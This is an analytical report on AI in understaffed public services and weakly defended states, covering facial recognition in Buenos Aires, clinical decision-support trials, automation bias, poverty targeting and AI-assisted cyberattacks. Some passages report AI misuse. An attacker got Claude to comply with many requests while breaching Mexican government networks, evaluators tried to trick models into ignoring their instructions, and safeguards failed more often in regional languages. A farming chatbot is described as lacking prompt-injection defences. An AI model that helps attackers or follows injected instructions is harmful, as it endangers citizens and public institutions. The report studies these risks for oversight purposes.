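In 2019 police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station in Buenos Aires and accused him of a robbery in a distant place where he had never been. The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024) reports that campaigners cite his case against facial recognition. The city had begun in 2019 to run street-camera footage through its Fugitive Facial Recognition System, which compares passers-by with photographs of wanted people. The law allowed police to use it only to look for people on a national list of fugitives or named in a court order.

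The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA), a non-profit, challenged the system in court in 2020, and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS), a human rights organisation, joined the case. The judge, Andrés Gallardo, asked for the list of fugitives and for the names of everyone whose data the national identity registry had passed to the city. The list of fugitives had fewer than 40,000 names, but the records showed almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to CELS (2023).

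Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that an expert examination in July 2022 then found 15,459 people in the search system who were not on the list. The examination also found that someone had deleted hundreds of records and that the system could be manipulated, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*. Gallardo could not find out who had supplied the face-matching algorithm.

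The city argued that its agreement with the registry also covered other police work, so the 10 million queries are not a reliable measure of misuse. The 15,459 names are harder to explain, although the city also disputed the expert report. A prosecutor accepted that there might have been irregularities but thought they came from how officials ran the system and were no reason to strike down the rules that created it.

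The city blamed wrongful arrests on errors in the national list, and said there had been no false matches since it adjusted the software in September 2019. The list was certainly poor. A clean-up in 2020 cut it from 46,000 records to 33,000, and Amnesty International attributes several wrongful detentions to bad data. But the software was proprietary and nobody had audited it independently, so outsiders couldn't check the claim about false matches. The claimants' estimate was weak too. They divided 1,648 people brought before the courts by 3,059 alerts and concluded that the system was right about 54% of the time. The two counts ended on different dates, and the city pointed out that one person could set off several alerts.

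The main abuse was discovered by comparing one list of names with another, which required no understanding of the algorithm. City law provided for a special committee of legislators to monitor the system, but in April 2022 a judge found that the legislature had apparently not formed it. Someone with access and a legal duty to look could have found the extra names much sooner.

In September 2022 a second judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had put the system into use unconstitutionally. By then the city had gotten Gallardo removed from the case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* notes that the ruling treats privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. The collective right matters for oversight because most of the 15,459 people probably did not know that police were searching for them and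 so could not have sued.

An appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023 and set conditions for restarting the system, including working oversight bodies, public information about how the system operates and a study of whether it affects some groups differently. In February 2024 the system was still off because the parties had not agreed on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. It was still suspended when Amnesty International published its report in August 2026.

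This case supports premise 1 more strongly than the child-welfare audit does, because the court could act on what the examination found. But the court had power only over the city's own system. According to Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026), similar systems have been spreading in several Argentine provinces, and official information about them is hard to get.

### Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia

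Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen AI systems with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a chatbot for government services in Kenya, software that detects cashew disease in Ghana and a crop-mapping system in Telangana. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't call these assessments audits, because they were lighter than audits and tailored to GIZ's needs. Developers shared documents, code, data and models, and Eticas looked for problems with bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security.

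Most of the projects were at an early stage, so the assessments are better evidence of design faults than of harm in use. The team estimating coffee yields in Uganda needed to balance the numbers of men and women in its training data and remove farmers' identities before publishing anything. In Rwanda, the assessors recommended adding population and construction data so that the landslide maps would reflect changes in where people live.

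A farming advice system for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, which uses a language model that retrieves documents before answering, had different weaknesses. Its developers had tested it with prepared questions and arranged human review of sensitive topics. But they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that the model reads, and no plan for incidents involving AI. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, so it was also unclear who would be responsible if a farmer lost a crop because of bad advice.

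The assessors found material risks in all thirteen systems. This is unsurprising, because an assessor who looks at five kinds of risk in a young project will nearly always find something to improve. The assessments had no error rates or common scale of severity, so they can't establish how many of the systems would have done serious harm. They do show that small teams can carry out useful checks in places with little money or data.

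The audits also show that a good model isn't enough if institutions can't act on its output. A landslide warning saves people only if officials can get it to the village and move them out. Several of Eticas's most consequential findings were about institutions that lacked the staff or mandate to respond to a system's output.

### How far this evidence can be trusted

A development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for each of Eticas's engagements. This could bias the results in either direction, because a funder might pick a system that already worries it or a cooperative team with little to hide. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the Laura audit, and Early Warning System's *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists a project the bank had on another Laura product. The bank was therefore not a disinterested party,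 but this doesn't discredit the audit, which criticises Laura in several places.

Selective publication probably makes the audit record look better than it should. Eticas completed three full audits in the region, but its clients released only the one on Laura. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe that audit and the unreleased child-welfare audit in detail, and they consider the child-welfare report more alarming. The third audit examined software that matched job seekers to vacancies and covered a database of more than 25,000 people.

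The auditors, by contrast, have an interest in finding problems. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper argues that funders should require more audits. They disclose all this. Publication gives readers some protection. The Laura report includes the raw counts, so readers can see that its finding about young women depends on very few patients. Outsiders cannot check the child-welfare findings in the same way, but the most striking of them, such as the one about children absent from the model's training data, are matters of fact that an auditor would have little room to exaggerate.

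A more basic gap is that audits mostly measure the software's errors, not whether people would have been better off without it. Before they had a model, childhood offices still had to choose which families to visit, and they too must have missed children and favoured some groups. If they used to find only half of the children the state later separated from their families, a model that finds 73% could be an improvement despite its faults. A ministry could learn more if, for a few months, caseworkers drew up their own lists before seeing the model's, and it then followed up the children on both.

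The audits support a limited version of premise 4. The statistical models were well below the frontier of their day, and some had basic faults that went uncorrected for months or years. The Buenos Aires system did serious harm, and the child-welfare model created a serious risk of it. But the evidence that these systems outmatched their overseers is weaker. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the institutions missed the faults partly because nobody had run the relevant analyses, and that small teams with modest budgets found them using public methods. A ministry may be able to compare the ages of the children in its training data with the ages of those it scores, even if it has never done so.

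## AI as help for understaffed services, and whether staff catch its errors

A clinic with too few trained staff makes many mistakes even without AI, and hardly anyone checks for them. AI software could leave the clinic's patients better off even if its errors also go largely unchecked. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI in weak institutions is mainly a danger. If such cases are common, premise 4 needs qualifying, because a system could make serious errors and still reduce total harm.

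### The case for using AI now

Skilled staff are very scarce in some countries. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. According to the World Bank, fewer than 1,000 radiologists serve all low-income countries combined.

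Reaching a clinic does not guarantee good care either. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of people who died from treatable conditions had already reached the health system.

When it launched its 2026 report, the World Bank (2026) argued that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It said this would require, among other things, better electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. The forecast is hard to test, but good evidence supports some of the report's narrower examples.

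One example is screening for tuberculosis, a curable disease that kills more than a million people a year. Software can flag likely cases on chest X-rays, including in people who have no symptoms yet, and the World Health Organization has recommended it since 2021. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a government assessment found one such product more accurate and cheaper than the radiologists who would otherwise read the images. But at screening camps in Nigeria, where staff already asked people about their symptoms, adding AI-assisted X-rays found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

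Speed can matter as much as accuracy. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Software can grade a photograph of the eye for this damage while the patient is still in the clinic. In Rwanda, immediate grading raised the rate of follow-up on referrals by 30%, compared with grading by a person who reported back later.

Outside health, Kenya's courts use an algorithm to help assign mediators. The courts introduced mediation in 2016 to reduce a large backlog, but officers had to find mediators by telephone and keep track of them in spreadsheets, which could take ten days per case. The algorithm now suggests a mediator based on accreditation, availability and the outcomes of past cases, and the courts assign most cases within a day. It handles more than 10,000 cases a year and more than 1,500 mediators. The World Bank also reports a projected increase of up to 8% in the rate of resolved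 cases.

Weak review is much easier to tolerate in the Kenyan system than in Telangana's ration software. In Kenya, court officers still make the final assignment, and a poor match probably delays the parties but leaves them free to go to trial. The Telangana software also processed large numbers of official records, but its mistakes deprived families of food.

The World Bank is more cautious about using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise frontline health workers, and describes this use as not yet a priority.

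### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the visit notes to a language model whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The first study used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

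The model rates the notes green, yellow or red. Clinicians can ignore a yellow alert but must open a red one before they continue, though they can still reject the advice. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for help, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. It prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. This strongly supports the claim that the existing service is poor, especially since Penda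 is better organised than many of its neighbours.

The clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

However, several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, and the physicians judged written notes, which can improve without any change in the patient's health. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

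Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial at Penda, published in June 2026, to test whether the tool improved patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

These raw rates slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the two groups did not see the same mix of patients. At one clinic, the AI group saw 329 patients and the other group saw 24. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

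In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues reasonably conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure, so 13 fewer would be a large improvement, and the trial can't quite rule that out. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to measure modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions.

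The trial's other results were better. Experts who read notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

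The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the University of Birmingham announced it under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The title is accurate about the notes but leaves out the main result.

It is unclear how well the tool would work elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so a clinic with worse care might gain more from the tool. But that clinic might also get much of the same gain from something simpler. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced reminders based on fixed rules, without AI, alongside other efforts to improve quality. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines was over 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%.

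### Better notes without clearly better care

A study in Nigeria examined the difference between good notes and good care directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Each patient went through the same steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
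2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one the model had influenced.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

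The model could only work with what the health worker had noticed and written down, so it might suggest a sensible treatment for the recorded symptoms but miss a symptom nobody had asked about. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physicians had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

These results make it harder to rely on the error reductions in the first Kenyan study, because its reviewers also worked from notes. They don't refute that study, since the health workers in Kano had different training and a different tool. The Kano study also measured agreement with one physician, who may have been wrong, and the health workers would normally have referred more than three quarters of its patients to a physician.

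Few other studies can show whether AI helps understaffed health services. The World Bank cites a review that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested a frontline care tool with real patients and staff in a setting with few resources, and only 17 of those measured its effect on patients' health, the quality or quantity of care, or costs.

The World Bank summarises this as 0.2% of articles on AI in health care. That is slightly misleading, because the review had already excluded studies from well-resourced hospitals, some of which may also have measured patient outcomes. But 17 studies is still very little evidence for the countries the World Bank advises.

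### Automation bias

Most of these tools rely on a person to reject bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one should reject it, can defeat this oversight even when the reviewer has the information, skill and authority to overrule the machine. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

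A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether training prevents automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

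Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the whole effect came from the three cases with planted errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

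The trial was small and used written cases. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed AI advice do worse than doctors working without AI. But it is good evidence that a training course does not make doctors reliable at catching a model's mistakes.

Experience helps staff somewhat in catching AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

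| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A district hospital that relies on junior staff would be closer to the first row than the last. A real product might make errors less often than this one, but rarer errors could also make readers less watchful.

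Newer studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, have found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe, which is a concern for any service short of staff. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), but pathologists adopted its error and reached a harmful conclusion in only 12 (0.2% of all readings). Overall, they were more accurate with the model than without it. A reliable model can therefore be useful even if its users miss some of its mistakes.

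Staff can also reject good advice. In the Kenyan randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert. The panel rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and was neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

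At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions that clinicians made at Penda involved good advice, because the panel rated all but 82 of the alerts as appropriate. Automation bias was therefore not the main problem there. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

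Research in richer countries also casts doubt on how much human review adds. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians using a language model scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for physicians without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians. A 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using the model still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

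It may become reasonable for clinics to let the model decide in some narrow tasks, such as reading an X-ray, but written cases leave out much of the clinical work. Somebody has to notice the symptoms, examine the patient and ask the right questions. In a Rwandan study that recorded consultations to avoid relying on written notes, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

### Unofficial use in courts and offices

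The trials tested tools that someone had carefully chosen and set up, but many public employees use a chatbot on their own. In the UNESCO survey of judicial workers, 44% had used AI but only 9% had received guidance, so about four in five users, if not more, had received none.

The survey doesn't show how often AI affected a ruling, since using it to tidy an email is very different from using it to summarise evidence. The World Bank also cites a study of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, in which nearly 70% preferred free public tools to the ones their employer provided. Almost half had uploaded their organisation's sensitive data to public platforms.

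Written guidelines are a sensible start, but probably not enough. The World Bank notes that repeated warnings have had little effect because people get used to them and click through them. The Pakistani physicians had far more preparation than a page of guidelines could provide, and they still accepted wrong advice.

### Answers in local languages

A model that works well in English may work less well in the language of the people it is meant to help. In the World Bank's survey of governments, more than 75% of the lower-income economies that responded considered limited AI capability in local languages an important barrier.

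Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies have tested part of this problem together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes gave the models prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and tried to trick them into ignoring their instructions. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

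The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The judges accepted more than 80% of one model's answers and more than 60% of the other's, so the choice of model may have mattered at least as much as the language. Invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

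Telugu is the most widely spoken language in Telangana, and Kiswahili is a national language of Kenya. A welfare office in either place should be wary of relying on a test conducted in English. But this exercise mainly measured whether models handled harmful requests safely, not how often a chatbot would give a pensioner the wrong eligibility rule. The results also come from a single run with few reviewers per language, and newer models may do better.

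The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Singapore tested models in ten Asia-Pacific languages in 2025 and found that people got around the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English.

Vij and colleagues also tried using another language model to judge the answers, which would make testing much cheaper. They found it promising as a first check but still wanted people to review subtle cases. This limits how much automation can make up for a government's shortage of reviewers.

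Taking part in such a test may not enable a country to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, while Singapore led the exercise and ran the models. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that it had the right to rerun the evaluation. If a Kenyan ministry later bought a different chatbot, it would need its own access, tools and staff to test it.

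### Comparing AI with the existing service

The relevant comparison for AI with weak review is the existing service with equally weak review. Almost any tool for a rural clinic would look bad compared with a well-staffed hospital, and a laboratory score would often overstate how well the tool works in the clinic.

A simple calculation shows how much the existing service matters. Let U be the score of staff working without AI, A their score when the AI is right, and B their score when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, staff with AI score

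(1 − w) × A + w × B,

and AI helps as long as w is below (A − U) / (A − B).

In the Pakistani trial, A was 84.9%. The flawed-advice group, whose advice contained errors in half of the cases, averaged 73.3%. If that group did as well as the other group on the remaining cases, B was about 61.7%. The trial did not measure U, so the values in this table are invented.

| Score without AI (U) | AI helps if it is wrong in fewer than |
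|---|---|
| 65% | 86% of cases |
| 75% | 43% of cases |
| 80% | 21% of cases |
| 84% | 4% of cases |

The worse a service already is, the more errors an AI can make and still improve it. This is the best argument against holding a clinic in Kano to the same standard for AI as a teaching hospital in London.

But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, though a missed case of meningitis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. It also leaves out how mistakes spread. Two tired clinicians will often make different errors, so a patient who gets bad advice at one clinic may get good advice at the next. If both clinics use the same model, they may repeat the same error. The Spanish judges warned of a similar problem with benefit software. A ministry also needs to estimate U and w to apply the rule, and most lower-income governments in the World Bank's survey have only basic means of evaluating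 their AI, or none.

In a fair comparison for a cash programme in Bangladesh, AI did worse than the usual method of finding poor households. The government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest 21% of households. The usual method is to visit every home, record what the family owns and estimate its consumption from that, which is slow, expensive and often inaccurate. The alternative was a machine-learning model that estimated poverty from more than 1,500 features of people's phone use.

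Researchers measured the consumption of 5,000 households, then used these data to build and compare both methods. The older method found 52% of the poor households and the phone model found 32%, while choosing at random would have found 21%. The phone model therefore missed about 42% more poor households than the older method (68% compared with 48%). If 21% of the 106,000 households that the programme considered were poor, the phone model would have missed roughly 4,500 more of them than the older method.

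The phone method had trouble partly because some poor families had no phone of their own or often changed numbers. The researchers could not match 6% of households to any phone records. Only 45% of households thought the method was fair.

The phone model was much cheaper to run than home visits, and the money saved could have gone to poor families. With the phone model, about 32% of the money would have reached poor households. If the older method directs 52% of its payments to them, it delivers more money to the poor unless the visits use up more than about 38% of the budget. This comparison leaves out the cost of the phone data, which would favor the older method further.

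Togo used a similar approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government needed to send emergency payments quickly and without personal contact. It had no comprehensive register of poor households and could not realistically visit every home, so it combined phone data with satellite images. This missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area would have. The phone model improved targeting in Togo but worsened it in Bangladesh, largely because the alternatives were different.

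The researchers in Bangladesh knew the phone model was worse because they had measured consumption in 5,000 homes. Without that survey, officials could have counted the payments and confirmed that they arrived, but would have had little sign that most of the money was going to the wrong households.

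## Attackers and fraudsters with AI where defences are thin

Most of the officials and companies behind the systems discussed so far meant them to be useful. Criminals and foreign spies also use AI, and no regulator can audit them. Premise 1 covers misuse as well as error. In cases of misuse, the overseer is whoever defends the target, such as a ministry's computer staff, a national cybersecurity agency, the police or an election authority. If these defenders are weak, an attacker may not need a very capable model to succeed.

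### The rise in intrusions in autumn 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC blamed widely available attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In describing the findings, Martin does not say how many attacks there were.

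A US warning followed on 5 December, when the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns around the world since at least October, with governments and police forces among the targets. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI and doesn't mean that the attackers have a superhuman system. The FBI did not name the agencies affected. But Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency had said that week that it was responding to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, including on state and local governments.

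The best figures come from Japan, where businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in the whole of September and 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The daily rate rose from about 10 reports in September to about 52 in October. These figures, from Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), leave out banks and telecoms companies. The 260 million in the title is twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

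Xinhua does not mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The figure of 830 covers all reported breaches, so it can't show how many AI made possible.

Britain, the United States and Japan are all rich, which doesn't fit well with the idea that weak states suffer most. Part of the explanation may be that rich countries are better at counting incidents. Japan has a commission that collects breach reports from businesses, and a country without one could have had as many breaches in October but no figures on them.

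### Ordinary good practice

According to Martin, the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. It concluded that standard good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Such practice includes installing updates, deleting old accounts, limiting who can reach which records and watching for unusual activity. Many organisations used to neglect some of this work without serious consequences. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers can now find and exploit these tolerated weaknesses at scale.

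This is good evidence for premise 2, since the same software would do little damage to a well-run office and a lot to a neglected one. But "preventable" attacks can still be hard to prevent in a large organisation, because an attacker needs only one badly kept machine to get in. The European Commission, which is not a low-capacity setting, reportedly suffered an AI-assisted breach in October. The NCSC also has some reason to stress how well good practice works, since promoting it is part of its job.

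The finding is less reassuring for a government that can't put good practice in place. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* puts cybersecurity spending at $1 per person in India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. Mexico has about 130 million people, so its spending comes to roughly $130 million a year.

Income explains part of this difference. Americans earn about 30 times as much as Indians on average, so India spends about the same share of its income on cybersecurity as the United States does. Americans earn only about six times as much as Mexicans, so Mexico spends a much smaller share. An Indian ministry's security staff cost less, but it still has to buy much of its equipment and software at world prices.

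The NCSC says that attackers' current AI tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. This weakness helps only governments that can afford to monitor their networks. In 2025, according to DCNN Magazine, the centre forecast that AI would inevitably widen the divide between organisations that have the resources to defend themselves and those that don't. David Chismon, a senior official at the centre, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

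### The Mexican agencies

The Israeli company Gambit Security says one person or a small group used AI to break into Mexican government networks between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state and local governments and Monterrey's water utility, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026). Gambit says 150 gigabytes were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has far fewer people, so the records must include companies, duplicates or the dead. In a later report, Gambit counted nine agencies and added 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

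Anthropic confirmed that someone had misused its model Claude and banned the accounts involved. Claude refused some requests but complied with many others. The role of OpenAI's models is less certain. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused to help, whereas Gambit counted 2,597 intelligence reports that the attacker produced with GPT-4.1.

Mexican officials have confirmed much less about the theft. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, reports that the anticorruption ministry was investigating whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their passwords. All the totals come from Gambit, which published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Gambit's evidence includes the attacker's conversations with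 Claude, so the company probably didn't invent the attack, but it had a strong incentive to make the attack look large.

Gambit thought standard controls could have prevented the damage. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* lists them as software updates, regular changes of passwords and keys, separation between networks, and monitoring of individual machines. The NCSC would recommend much the same. These defences were apparently missing elsewhere in the Mexican government. In what seems to be a separate leak, the national digital agency acknowledged that someone had misused valid passwords, and some systems were over 20 years old, according to TV Azteca. Private contractors ran some of the old platforms and had neglected maintenance and updates.

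Large data thefts from the Mexican state predate the use of AI. In September 2025 a leak affected nearly 20 million pensioners, and the social security institute blamed an insider. In the later attack, AI mainly replaced labour. Gambit found that the attacker had processed data from 305 servers, which would normally take a team.

The record also shows that little of the oversight came from Mexico. Gambit came across the evidence while looking for traces of hackers online, and only Anthropic and OpenAI could close the attacker's accounts. They could not have done this if the attacker had used an open-weight model, which people can run without an account.

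The case is mixed evidence for premise 4. GPT-4.1 was no longer OpenAI's best model, but Claude Code, which did most of the hands-on work, was among the strongest coding systems at the time. The British findings, in which attackers got by with cheap open models, are better evidence that an attacker doesn't need a frontier model.

### Costa Rica's emergency in 2022

Before criminals had capable AI, they could already disrupt the government of a middle-income state such as Costa Rica. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti attacked the country's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. The government declared a national emergency, the first by any country over a cyberattack. At the end of May a second attack, with ransomware called Hive, hit the public health service.

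The damage reached people outside both institutions. According to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, 3,160 teachers missed their pay, and the government had to arrange advances. At the health service, the attack affected 759 of 1,500 servers. Staff kept most care going with paper forms, but by 6 June they had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, about 7% of the total, QCostaRica reported.

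Estimates of the cost differ enormously. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024), a World Bank book, puts it at 2.4% of Costa Rica's annual GDP, or roughly $1.7 billion. The government spent $25 million on recovering data but still permanently lost some patients' clinical records, according to QCostaRica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*. The $25 million excludes delayed trade, unpaid work and other losses outside government offices, so the true cost was higher.

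The larger figure may be too high, because much of the revenue that seemed lost may only have arrived late or by another route. The credit-rating company Moody's (2022) noted that the government could not collect taxes digitally from late April to mid-June, but taxpayers could pay through their banks, and early reports indicated that money was still coming in.

Costa Rica had the legal authority to protect its systems and, within weeks, the political will, but it lacked defences that would have contained the attack and backups good enough to restore everything. An attacker with today's tools might do no more damage in a single attack than Conti did, but could attack many more ministries.

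### Deepfakes and a cancelled election

AI can also help people deceive citizens without breaking into government systems. In Nigeria, fraudsters have circulated deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, in which well-known newsreaders appear to recommend investments or medicines. Some Nigerian romance fraudsters, known as Yahoo Boys, have used deepfakes in video calls with victims abroad, so a shortage of investigators in Nigeria can lead to losses in other countries. It is hard to estimate how much AI has added to these losses, because romance fraud was common before deepfakes and many victims never report it or never learn that the face was fake.

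Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best-known case of a state cancelling a vote partly because of concerns about AI. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. The court's reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

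Georgescu's sudden rise on TikTok and his declaration of zero campaign spending are well documented. Romanian intelligence documents, which the president declassified two days before the ruling, alleged a coordinated network of accounts and hidden payments to influencers, and pointed to Russia, which denied involvement. The documents established much less about AI. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts can promote a candidate without generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system uses AI, and it spread the videos, but it spreads everything popular on TikTok. Nobody has shown how many votes any of this changed.

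The Romanian state had the power to act, but it acted very late. If the election authority had traced the campaign's money in early November, it could have demanded disclosure or had particular videos removed. After the first round, the court could only let a suspect result stand or throw out more than nine million votes. The formula for uncorrected errors counts a late correction the same as any other, so it understates the harm in a case like this.

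### Which countries suffer most

Vergara Cobos assembled the broadest data on where attacks occur. Her team used AI to search millions of online articles in 98 languages, found more than 30,000 publicly disclosed incidents from about a decade, and combined them with a University of Maryland database. The pattern of attacks differs between rich and developing countries.

| Disclosed incidents, 2014–2023 | High-income countries | Developing countries |
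|---|---|---|
| Share of world total | About 70% | About 30% |
| Mainly financial motive | 80% | 41% |
| Disrupted a service rather than exploiting data | 37% | 51% |
| Most affected sector | Health care | Public administration |

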